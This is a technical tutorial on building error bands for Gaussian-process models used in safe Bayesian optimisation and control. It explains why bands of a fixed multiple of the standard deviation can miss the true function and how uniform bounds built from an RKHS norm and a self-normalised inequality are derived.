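# Calibrated error bands for Gaussian-process models in safe learning and control

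## How a Gaussian-process model predicts and what a safety constraint requires of it

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. As a regression model, it uses noisy measurements of an unknown function to give a prediction at every input, along with a standard deviation that expresses the prediction's uncertainty. The method is also called Kriging, and its standard textbook is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006). In safe learning and control, GPs are used where a bad prediction can break a machine or injure a person. An algorithm draws an error band around the prediction and permits only actions that meet the safety constraint for every function inside the band. If the true function leaves the band, the algorithm may approve an unsafe action.

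A drone makes a convenient example. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a quadrotor by flying it with one parameter setting after another. Each candidate setting x leads to a flight, and a flight can yield, among other things, the smallest distance between the vehicle and an obstacle. Call that distance f(x), and call the least acceptable clearance h. The constraint is then

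f(x) ≥ h.

Nobody has a formula for f, so the only way to learn about it is to fly, and every flight gives a noisy reading. Every setting tried during tuning must satisfy the constraint, not just the final, optimised one, because a setting that violates it could cause a crash.

Other applications have the same form. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, mention medical devices, where x is a treatment setting and f(x) the patient's comfort. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, tuned a real Furuta pendulum (a pendulum on the end of a motor-driven rotating arm) with a threshold on each unknown constraint function. Most such work uses GPs, though other models are possible. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning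 and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers or robots on hardware with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to past experiments and uses it to choose the next one. All but one used a GP.

### From measurements to a prediction

The model starts from a prior, a distribution over functions that holds before any measurement. Under a GP prior, the function values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix the prior: a mean function, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

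k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length-scale. The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, about 0.61 when they lie one length-scale apart and about 0.01 at three length-scales. Nearby settings therefore have similar clearances under this prior, and distant ones have next to nothing to do with each other. Functions drawn from it are infinitely differentiable. The Matérn kernels, another popular family, have an extra parameter that allows rougher functions.

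Suppose that n experiments at inputs x₁, …, xₙ have returned the values yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is noise. Write y for the vector of these values, K for the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and k(x) for the vector with entries k(xᵢ, x). Let λ be the noise variance that the user enters in the model. Conditioning the prior on the measurements gives another GP, the posterior, with mean and variance

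μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

The first formula is simpler than it looks. Grouping everything except y into a weight vector gives

μ(x) = w(x)ᵀ y = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ, with w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights wᵢ(x) that depend on where x lies relative to the data. The noise εᵢ in each measurement is multiplied by the same weight, so the noise shifts the prediction by exactly w₁(x)ε₁ + … + wₙ(x)εₙ.

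With the kernel and λ held fixed, σ(x) depends only on where the experiments took place, because the measured values do not appear in the formula for σ²(x). Even a measurement that strongly disagrees with the model changes μ but not σ.

For example, with one measurement y₁ = 2 at x₁ = 0, ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.25, the matrix K + λI is the number 1.25, and the single weight is w₁(x) = k(x, 0)/1.25. At x = 0 the prediction is 2/1.25 = 1.6, because λ allows for noise in the reading and so pulls the estimate towards the prior mean of zero. The variance there is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, so σ(0) is about 0.45. One length-scale away, the prediction falls to 0.97 and σ rises to 0.84.

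Now add a second measurement, y₂ = 1 at x₂ = 1:

| Input x | w₁(x) | w₂(x) | μ(x) | σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Halfway between the two measurements, both have equal weight. At x = 2, the first measurement has a negative weight, so the prediction continues some of the decline from 2 to 1 between the two inputs. At x = 5, the data have no influence and the prediction is the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

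### The function space behind the kernel

The calculation so far treats f as a random draw from the prior. This is awkward for a safety guarantee, because the drone has one clearance function, which is fixed by physics but unknown to the engineer. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore take f as fixed and apply probability only to the process that generates the data. Some restriction on f has to replace the prior, since an arbitrary function could take any value between two measurements. This restriction usually comes from the kernel.

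Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that it generates. Its simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

f(·) = a₁k(·, z₁) + … + aₘk(·, zₘ),

with any centres zᵢ and any positive or negative weights aᵢ. The squared norm of such a function is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Adding the limits of sequences that converge in this norm completes the space. A single squared-exponential bump of height 2 has norm 2.

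The norm grows with the size of a function and also with its wiggliness, which a periodic example makes exact. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, consider a kernel on the interval from 0 to 1,

k(x, x') = 1 + 2 Σₘ m⁻²ˢ cos(2πm(x − x')),

where the sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3, … and the whole number s sets the smoothness. In its RKHS the wave √2·cos(2πmx), which completes m oscillations on the interval, has norm mˢ. With s = 2, one oscillation gives a norm of 1, two give 4, and ten give 100, although all three waves have the same height. A larger s would make the ten-fold wave costlier still. The norm is thus a property of the function and the kernel together, and the same f can have a small norm under one kernel and a huge or infinite one under another.

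Safety analyses typically assume that f lies in the RKHS of the chosen kernel and that the user knows a number B with ‖f‖ ≤ B. Every function in the space satisfies |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x), so with the squared-exponential kernel above, B = 3 confines f to values between −3 and 3 before any measurement. The bound on the norm also limits how sharply f can turn between two data points. A tight value of B is hard to obtain in practice, as Tokmak and colleagues stress.

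This assumption differs from the GP prior and is not simply a stricter version of it. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, a function drawn from the GP prior lies outside it with probability one. Typical draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS.

The prediction formula survives the change of viewpoint nonetheless. Kernel ridge regression is a method without any probability in it. It looks for the function g in the RKHS that minimises

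Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖g‖²,

a compromise between fitting the data and keeping the norm small. The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, but the minimiser has to be a weighted sum of the n bumps centred on the data. To see why, split any candidate g into a part built from those bumps and a part orthogonal to them. The value g(xᵢ) equals the inner product of g with the bump k(·, xᵢ), so the orthogonal part changes no fitted value and only adds to the norm. Dropping it always improves the score. What remains is an ordinary quadratic problem in n coefficients. The vector (K + λI)⁻¹y solves it, and the resulting function is exactly μ(x).

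Kanagawa and colleagues divide the sum of squares by n, so their λ equals the noise variance divided by n. The version here omits that division, following *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026). In either version, GP users interpret λ in terms of the noise variance, while ridge-regression users treat it as a regularisation parameter that controls the penalty on complexity. λ need not match the real noise. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe point out that their guarantees hold for any admissible λ, with a separate constant R describing the actual noise.

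The constant R usually enters through the assumption that the zero-mean noise ε is sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning that E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s. The tails of such noise are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) states that many applications violate this assumption.

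### From a band to a safe action

An error band is the region between μ(x) − η(x) and μ(x) + η(x), where the half-width η(x) is a function that the user can compute from the data and the assumptions. "The band contains f with probability 1 − δ" can mean two things. Pointwise coverage is the weaker property:

for all x: P[ |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Uniform coverage moves "for all x" inside the probability:

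P[ for all x: |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Pointwise coverage allows a small chance at each input that the function lies outside the band, and different noise may cause these misses at different inputs. Under uniform coverage, the whole function lies inside the band with probability at least 1 − δ. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, call such an η a probabilistic uniform error bound.

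A uniform band leads to safety in three lines:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) ≥ μ(x) − η(x) at every input x.
2. The algorithm uses only inputs at which μ(x) − η(x) ≥ h.
3. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) ≥ h at every input that the algorithm uses.

The inputs that pass the test in line 2 form the safe set. In the two-point example above, let h = 0.5 and, for illustration, η(x) = 2σ(x). The lower edge of the band is about 0.7 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 0.5, so both inputs are in the safe set. At x = 2 it is about −1.4, so the algorithm cannot choose that input, even though f(2) may be acceptable. The input x = 1 also fails, with a lower edge of 0.13, even though the measurement there was twice the threshold.

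The same reasoning applies to more complex control problems. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe describe the general approach, which is to derive a set of possible models that contains the true system with high probability, then find a controller that works for every model in the set. With several constraints, all the bands must hold at once, so Tokmak and colleagues bound the probability that any of their functions leaves its band at any parameter.

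Pointwise coverage would be enough if someone picked x before collecting the data. But an algorithm computes the band first and then looks for inputs where the lower edge is high. The lower edge can be high because f is high there or because noise has pushed μ up, and the search tends to select both kinds of input.

Suppose a bench test has produced data on 100 settings, so far apart that their errors are practically independent, and the true value at each is slightly below h. At each setting, there is a 5% chance that the lower edge of the band is above the true value and high enough to pass the safety test. Pointwise coverage with δ = 0.05 allows this. An engineer who chooses one setting in advance has a 5% risk of wrongly approving it. But if the algorithm scans all 100, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 99.4%, and any setting it then uses is unsafe. In a real GP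 model, errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, which lowers this probability but does not remove the selection effect. Uniform coverage removes it because a band that contains the true values at all inputs also contains the true value at the input the algorithm picks, whatever its selection rule.

Repetition raises the same difficulty along the time axis. A tuning run updates the band after each experiment, so there is a sequence of bands with means μₜ and half-widths ηₜ. Twenty separate uniform guarantees with δ = 0.05 could, in the worst case, fail on twenty non-overlapping occasions and leave no guarantee for the run as a whole. Analyses of safe Bayesian optimisation therefore ask for

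P[ for all x and all t: |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ ηₜ(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A controller that learns its model once, offline, can do without the "all t", as Teutsch and colleagues note.

A sufficiently wide band always contains the true function, but widening the band leaves fewer inputs that the algorithm can certify as safe. Before the algorithm has any data, the bound B allows f to be as low as −B wherever k(x, x) = 1, so the algorithm cannot certify any input for a threshold above −B. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that the user supplies some initial safe settings, from a simulation or from experience. After that, the band has to shrink fast enough to certify new ones, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues warn that an overly conservative band can prevent exploration completely.

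## Why a band of one standard deviation can miss the true function

The obvious error band is the model's mean plus or minus its standard deviation, μ(x) ± σ(x), or a fixed multiple of it, μ(x) ± βσ(x). Stenger and colleagues find that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe object that it is unclear how to derive such a constant from properties of the real system. In a proven bound, by contrast, each ingredient (the noise level, the norm bound, the allowed failure probability) has a clear meaning.

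Several effects can put the true function outside a one-standard-deviation band, and some need a much larger increase in β to correct than others.

### Coverage at one input and at many

Suppose the model is exactly right, meaning that f is a draw from the GP prior and the noise is Gaussian with variance λ. Given the data, f(x) at an input x picked beforehand is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). A normal variable lies within one standard deviation of its mean with probability 68.3%, so even with a correct model, the band μ(x) ± σ(x) misses f(x) almost one time in three.

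A safety argument needs the band to hold at many inputs at once. If the errors at ten inputs were independent, a one-σ band would contain all ten values with probability 0.683¹⁰, or about 2%:

| Half-width | 1 input | 10 independent inputs | 100 independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 68.3% | 2.2% | practically 0 |
| 2σ | 95.4% | 63% | 0.9% |
| 3σ | 99.7% | 97% | 76% |

Real GP errors are correlated, so the table only illustrates the effect. Neighbouring inputs tend to be inside the band together or outside it together, and for Gaussian errors the joint probability of coverage is at least as high as it would be if the errors were independent (Šidák's inequality). But inputs that are far enough apart have nearly independent errors. Under the squared-exponential prior, values three length-scales apart have a correlation of about 0.01, so before any data arrive, an interval 27 length-scales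 long contains ten inputs with almost independent values. A tuning problem with three parameters, each ranging over such an interval, contains a thousand. A 3σ band would contain the function's values at all of them with a probability of only about 7%.

If covering many inputs at once were the only problem, a moderately wider band would solve it. A joint probability of 95% requires a half-width of β = 2.80 standard deviations for ten independent inputs, 3.47 for a hundred and 4.05 for a thousand.

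### One fixed function instead of an average over functions

The probabilities so far are averages over both the noise and functions drawn from the prior. The drone has one fixed clearance function, so only the noise varies between repetitions.

The one-measurement example from the previous section is enough to show the difference. With a reading y₁ at x = 0 and λ = 0.25, the prediction there is 0.8y₁ and σ(0) is 0.45. Let the noise really be Gaussian with variance 0.25, and hold the true value f(0) = c fixed. The error of the prediction is then

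μ(0) − c = 0.8ε − 0.2c.

The first term is noise with standard deviation 0.4. The second is a bias from the pull towards zero, and it grows with c. If the engineer repeats the measurement many times, the band contains the true value this often:

| True value f(0) | μ ± σ | μ ± 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 97% |
| 1 | 68% | 96% |
| 2 | 53% | 89% |
| 3 | 35% | 77% |
| 5 | 8% | 40% |

Averaging the coverage over all possible values of c, weighted by the prior (a normal distribution with standard deviation 1), gives exactly 68.3% and 95.4%. The model's figures are therefore correct on average, but they overstate the coverage for a system with f(0) = 3. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) makes the same point in general terms, noting that the truth may fall outside a Bayesian credible set much more often than the set's stated level implies.

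Without noise the gap becomes starker, because one can construct a function that the data do not reveal at all. Set λ = 0, let the data be exact values at x₁, …, xₙ, and pick any other input x\* with σ(x\*) > 0. Define

v(·) = k(·, x\*) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x\*) k(·, xᵢ), with w(x\*) = K⁻¹k(x\*).

This is the kernel bump at x\* minus its best approximation by the bumps at the data points. It has three useful properties:

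1. At every data point v is zero, because the weights solve the equations Σᵢ wᵢ(x\*)k(xⱼ, xᵢ) = k(xⱼ, x\*).
2. At x\* it equals k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*)ᵀK⁻¹k(x\*), which is σ²(x\*).
3. Its squared norm is σ²(x\*) as well. The inner product of v with a bump k(·, x) is v(x), so ‖v‖² = v(x\*) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x\*)v(xᵢ), and the sum vanishes by the first property.

Now let the true function be f = (B/σ(x\*))·v, which has norm B. Every measurement returns zero, so the prediction is zero everywhere, but f(x\*) = Bσ(x\*). For any B above 1 the one-σ band misses f at x\*, and for B above 2 the two-σ band does too. The measurements have no noise, so repeating the experiment at the same inputs produces the same miss.

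For a concrete case, take exact measurements at 0 and 1, a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, x\* = 2 and B = 3. The weights are −0.37 and 0.83, σ(2) is 0.74, and

f(x) = 4.06·[k(x, 2) + 0.37·k(x, 0) − 0.83·k(x, 1)].

This function is zero at both data points and 2.22 at x = 2, where the two-σ band ends at 1.48. The function −f fits the same data and equals −2.22 at x = 2, while the lower edge μ − σ there is −0.74. If −f were the true function and the safety threshold were h = −1, an algorithm that relied on the one-σ band would approve this input even though it is unsafe.

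The miss extends beyond a narrow spike at x\*. The value v(x) is the GP's posterior covariance between x and x\*, so the error at any other unmeasured input x is B times σ(x) times the absolute posterior correlation between x and x\*. With B = 3, the true function lies outside the one-σ band wherever this absolute correlation exceeds one third.

Kanagawa and colleagues prove that, without noise, σ(x) is exactly the largest possible error at x over all functions with norm at most 1. The error for a function of norm B is therefore at most Bσ(x). *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) explains that the posterior variance is an average-case error in the Bayesian interpretation and a worst-case error in the frequentist one. Under the frequentist interpretation, a band of one standard deviation is guaranteed to contain the true function only if the function's norm is at most 1.

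Kanagawa and colleagues also attribute the miscalibration to the band's width not depending on the measured values. They recommend using those values to choose the kernel or its parameters, for example by maximum likelihood. This often helps, but it fails for the function above, whose measured values are all zero. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the kernel's overall scale is then zero, so the band has zero width around the prediction.

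### Inputs chosen with the help of the band

The selection effect from the previous section is large for narrow bands. Suppose ten well-separated settings all have the same true clearance, with enough readings at each to make the pull towards the prior mean negligible. The predictions then have independent errors of standard deviation σ. At a setting chosen in advance, the lower edge μ − σ lies above the true clearance with probability 16%. The algorithm instead chooses the setting with the highest prediction, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. For a two-σ band, selection raises the probability from 2.3% to 21%.

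The 82% figure holds for one fixed function, which may well have a flat stretch of equally good settings. A Bayesian would rightly point out that it does not hold on average over functions drawn from the prior. If f is such a draw, the posterior already takes all the data into account, so coverage at one selected input stays at 68% whatever the selection rule. Ten settings with practically identical clearances would be a rare coincidence under such a prior, and the setting with the highest prediction would usually be a good one.

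Selection also decides which data exist. The algorithm measures where earlier, noisy results told it to, so the inputs themselves depend on the noise. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, prove that this can spoil the band even at a single input that the user fixed before the first measurement. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one coordinate and a periodic kernel in another, where a parameter s > 1/2 sets the smoothness of the periodic part. The true function is a simple straight slope with norm B, the noise is Gaussian, and a specially built rule picks each input in the light of the earlier readings. For large enough n, with probability at least 6/11, the error at the fixed input divided by σ is at least a constant times

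B + (R/√λ)·(n/λ)^(1/(4s)).

With s = 1, the second term doubles each time the number of measurements grows sixteenfold. Eventually it exceeds any constant β.

When the inputs are independent of the noise and the kernel is sufficiently regular, standard bounds need to widen only logarithmically with n. The construction uses a worst-case kernel and a worst-case rule for choosing inputs, and a practical algorithm may behave far better. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels allow slower growth.

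### Misses in simulated data

Teutsch and colleagues plot a regression example in which the true function is known. The kernel is exp(−(x − x')²), the noise parameter R and √λ are both 0.1, the norm bound is B = 5, and the uniform band has δ = 0.001. The one-σ band lies entirely inside the uniform band, and the true function leaves the one-σ band in places. The evidence is one data set and one function, chosen to illustrate a point. The comparison also puts the one-σ band at somewhat of a disadvantage, since at δ = 0.001 even a pointwise interval from a correct model would need a half-width of 3.29σ.

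Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested how often a band of β = 2 standard deviations, a width people use in practice, misses the true function. They generated 100 random functions on [−2, 2], each with norm 10 in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.2/√2 (about 0.14). For each function they generated 10,000 data sets, each with 100 inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 on the function values. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set and checked on a fine grid over [−2, 2] whether the band contained the function. On average, the band failed to contain the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

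The violation counts have a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If every function had the same 27% chance of a violation in each data set, the standard deviation would be only about 45. For counts between 0 and 10,000 that average 2,727, the largest possible standard deviation is about 4,450, reached only if every count is either 0 or 10,000. The observed value is not far below this limit, so for most functions the band must have held almost always or failed almost always. Whether the band worked depended mainly on the function and much less on the noise, as expected from the argument about fixed functions.

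The sampling scheme is a likely cause of the violations, because three quarters of the interval on which the band had to hold contained no data. A few length-scales away from the data, the model falls back to the prior, with prediction 0 and standard deviation 1, so the two-σ band runs from −2 to 2. A function of norm 10 can take values of up to 10 there. If it exceeds 2 anywhere in that region, practically every data set yields a violation, since measurements taken between 0 and 1 carry almost no information about the function there.

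The 27% is not the risk of an accident, since a cautious algorithm may not go so far from its data. But the standard safety proof assumes a band that holds everywhere, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues also saw safety violations when they ran an actual optimisation algorithm with β = 2.

The violation rate also depends on how the experimenter makes the test functions. In earlier experiments, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe used proven scaling factors of about 4.2 to 5.0. They drew 50 inputs from the whole domain, repeated this 10,000 times for each of 50 functions, and found no violations. The two set-ups differ in more than β, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. They also warn that a recipe for random functions may favour certain shapes, while a guarantee has to hold for every admissible function. When the GP had the wrong length-scale, functions from one recipe violated the band too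 often, while functions from another did not.

### When the model's own bands are too wide

Whether GP uncertainty is too optimistic depends on how smooth the prior is compared with the true function. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017) showed this in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*. They fixed the true function, let the number of randomly placed measurements grow, and calculated how often the model's own intervals contain the truth.

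If the prior is rougher than the truth, the intervals are moderately conservative. For a one-dimensional input, a nominal 95% interval at a single input covers the truth 97.6% of the time with a prior of smoothness 2, and 96.9% with a prior of smoothness 3. In the first row of the table for f(0), the variance σ² = 0.2 consists of 0.16 for the noise and 0.04 for the bias expected under the prior. When that bias is absent, the allowance for it makes the interval wider than the noise requires. For smoothness 2, the posterior variance is in the limit a third larger than the variance caused by noise, so an interval of 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side spans 2.26 noise standard deviations on either side.

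If the prior is smoother than the truth, then for some true functions the bias shrinks more slowly than the band, so coverage tends to zero as data accumulate. When the prior and the truth are equally smooth, coverage can tend to any value between 0 and 1, depending on the sequence of functions.

Yang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulation with 1,000 data sets per setting, this time for bands that are meant to contain the whole function. Such a band is wider than μ ± βσ with β taken from a single-input table, because they choose one common half-width so that the posterior probability of the entire function lying inside equals the nominal level. For a nominal level of 90%, they obtained:

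| Matérn prior | 200 measurements | 500 measurements | 2,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.1 (very rough) | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ν = 0.15 | 93.9% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| ν = 1.2 (smoother than the truth) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2022) also finds this asymmetry in an approximate form of GP regression that needs less computation. The credible sets cover functions at least as smooth as the prior, but coverage may be bad when the prior is too smooth.

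These positive results do not conflict with the function that vanishes at every data point. That function depends on where the measurements lie. Yang and colleagues keep one function and let the measurements fill the domain, so sooner or later some of them land where the function is not zero. For safe learning the reassurance is limited. The drone's tuning run starts with a handful of flights in one corner of the parameter space, and nobody knows in advance how smooth the clearance function is. (What a wrong kernel does to a proven band is a separate matter, which comes later.)

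For noise-free data, *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) uses the term "asymptotic honesty" for credible sets that shrink at the same rate as the true error. Sets with this property can still be unreliable at any finite number of measurements.

### Calibration on average

In much of machine learning, a model counts as well calibrated if its 95% intervals contain about 95% of held-out test values. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), for instance, includes the empirical coverage of nominal 95% intervals among its measures of uncertainty quality. This check is sensible, but passing it is little evidence of uniform coverage.

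If 95% intervals contain the noise-free true values at 950 of 1,000 test inputs, their average calibration is perfect, but the function lies outside the band at the other 50 inputs, so uniform coverage has failed for this data set. A band with proven uniform coverage would usually contain all 1,000 values, and judged by average calibration it would be badly calibrated because it is too wide.

Average coverage also doesn't show where the misses are. A band with 95% coverage might contain the true function throughout the well-measured part of the domain and miss it everywhere in the 5% that borders the safe set, where an exploring algorithm looks for its next experiment. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) notes that the coverage of the usual two-σ set depends on how well the GP assumptions match the data, so good coverage in one region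 does not guarantee it in another.

"Calibrated" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "well-calibrated" model as one whose confidence intervals contain the true dynamics with high probability. A model can pass a calibration test on held-out data and still not meet this definition.

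## How a band that covers the whole function is built

In the one-measurement example, the prediction error consisted of a noise term, 0.8ε, and a bias, −0.2f(0), from the pull towards zero. The same split works for any number of measurements and leaves a single random quantity to control. Methods for building a uniform band differ mainly in how they control it.

### Splitting the error

The prediction is μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(f(xᵢ) + εᵢ), so its error is

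f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x)f(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ.

The bracket is the error that the same weights would produce with noise-free readings. Every function value f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel bump k(·, x), so the bracket is the inner product of f with

v(·) = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x)k(·, xᵢ).

This is the function v from the noise-free counterexample, now with λ > 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bracket is at most ‖f‖·‖v‖ in absolute value, and therefore at most B‖v‖. The norm of v follows from the formula for weighted sums of bumps:

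‖v‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x)ᵀw(x) + w(x)ᵀKw(x) = σ²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖².

The last step uses (K + λI)w(x) = k(x), which gives k(x)ᵀw(x) = w(x)ᵀKw(x) + λ‖w(x)‖². With the abbreviation σ̃(x) = √(σ²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖²), the result is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ̃(x) + |w₁(x)ε₁ + … + wₙ(x)εₙ|.

Teutsch and colleagues build their band on this inequality. Older proofs have the larger term Bσ(x) in place of Bσ̃(x).

The term Bσ̃(x) is a bound that involves no probability. It holds at every x at once, for every function with norm at most B and for any choice of measured inputs. It cannot be made smaller at any x, because v, scaled to norm B as in the counterexample, reaches it.

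For the two measurements at 0 and 1 with λ = 0.25, the split looks like this:

| Input x | σ(x) | σ̃(x), from limited data | √λ‖w(x)‖, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The squares of the last two columns add up to σ²(x). Near the data, most of σ(x) comes from noise. At x = 5 the weights are practically zero, so noise in the readings has almost no effect on the prediction, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lack of data. The band βσ(x) multiplies both parts by β, although the part from limited data only needs the factor B.

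The noise part is easy to bound at one input. If the engineer fixes the measured inputs in advance and the noise terms are independent and sub-Gaussian with parameter R, their weighted sum is sub-Gaussian with parameter R‖w(x)‖. With probability at least 1 − δ, its absolute value is then at most

R‖w(x)‖·√(2 ln(2/δ)).

For δ = 0.01, the square root is 3.26. But this coverage is only pointwise. The domain contains infinitely many inputs, so summing the failure probabilities over all of them gives no useful bound.

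### One noise bound for every input

One solution is to separate the noise from x. Let e(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ be the noise part. It is the prediction the model would return if the readings were pure noise, and it lies in the RKHS because it is a weighted sum of kernel functions.

For any function g in the RKHS, the inner product of g with v is g(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x)g(xᵢ). At the data points, v(xᵢ) = λwᵢ(x). Putting the two together gives

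g(x) = ⟨g, v⟩ + (1/λ) Σᵢ g(xᵢ)v(xᵢ).

The right-hand side is again an inner product of g and v, with an added contribution from the data points. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to it yields

|g(x)| ≤ √(‖v‖² + Σᵢ v(xᵢ)²/λ) · √(‖g‖² + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)²/λ).

The first square root equals √(σ̃²(x) + λ‖w(x)‖²), which is σ(x). For g = e, the second one works out as S/√λ, where

S² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

Hence |e(x)| ≤ σ(x)·S/√λ at every x. The number S depends on the noise and the measured inputs but not on x, so a single probabilistic bound on S covers the whole domain.

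The *self-normalised inequality* supplies this bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every number of measurements n,

S² ≤ R²·(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The name is easiest to understand when someone measures the same input n times and k(x, x) = 1. Then S² = (ε₁ + … + εₙ)²/(n + λ), the squared sum of the noise divided by a measure of how large that sum should be. The determinant is 1 + n/λ.

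The proof for this case uses a betting argument. Pick a number s and consider

Mₙ(s) = exp(s(ε₁ + … + εₙ) − ns²R²/2).

Each new reading multiplies Mₙ(s) by exp(sεₙ − s²R²/2), whose expected value is at most 1 for sub-Gaussian noise. Mₙ(s) therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair at best. The probability that such a fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. No single s works well at every n, so the proof averages over s, using a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(λR²). The average is still the fortune of such a gambler, and the integral has a closed form:

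√(λ/(n + λ)) · exp(S²/(2R²)).

Requiring this to stay below 1/δ and solving for S² gives the inequality. For a general kernel, the proof replaces the number s with a random function g drawn from a GP with covariance k/(λR²). The i-th reading contributes the factor exp(g(xᵢ)εᵢ − g(xᵢ)²R²/2), and averaging the product of these factors over g gives det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2)·exp(S²/(2R²)). This GP is only a device in the proof and requires no assumption about f.

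Ville's inequality covers the gambler's whole history, so the bound holds for all n at once with a single δ. The argument also lets the algorithm choose xₙ by any rule that uses only past data, because the value g(xₙ) is fixed before the new noise εₙ arrives. That noise only needs to be sub-Gaussian with parameter R given everything that has happened so far, including the choice of xₙ.

Combining the bound on S with the error split, and enlarging Bσ̃(x) to Bσ(x), gives a band with half-width βσ(x) and

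β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) used self-normalised processes to prove a tail bound for vector-valued martingales, which are sums of random vectors whose next term has mean zero given the past. They also used these processes to construct tighter confidence sets for least-squares estimates. In the doctoral thesis *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, Abbasi-Yadkori (2012) proved the theorem that leads to the formula for β.

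### What the formula gives in numbers

Suppose an engineer measures one drone setting 100 times, with k(x, x) = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. The standard deviation of the model at that setting is √(λ/(100 + λ)), or 0.01. The determinant is 1 + 100/0.01 = 10,001, with logarithm 9.21, and 2 ln(1/δ) is also 9.21. Since R/√λ = 1,

β = 2 + √18.42 ≈ 6.3,

and the half-width is 0.063. After 10,000 readings β has risen only to 6.8, while σ has fallen to 0.001, so the half-width is down to 0.0068.

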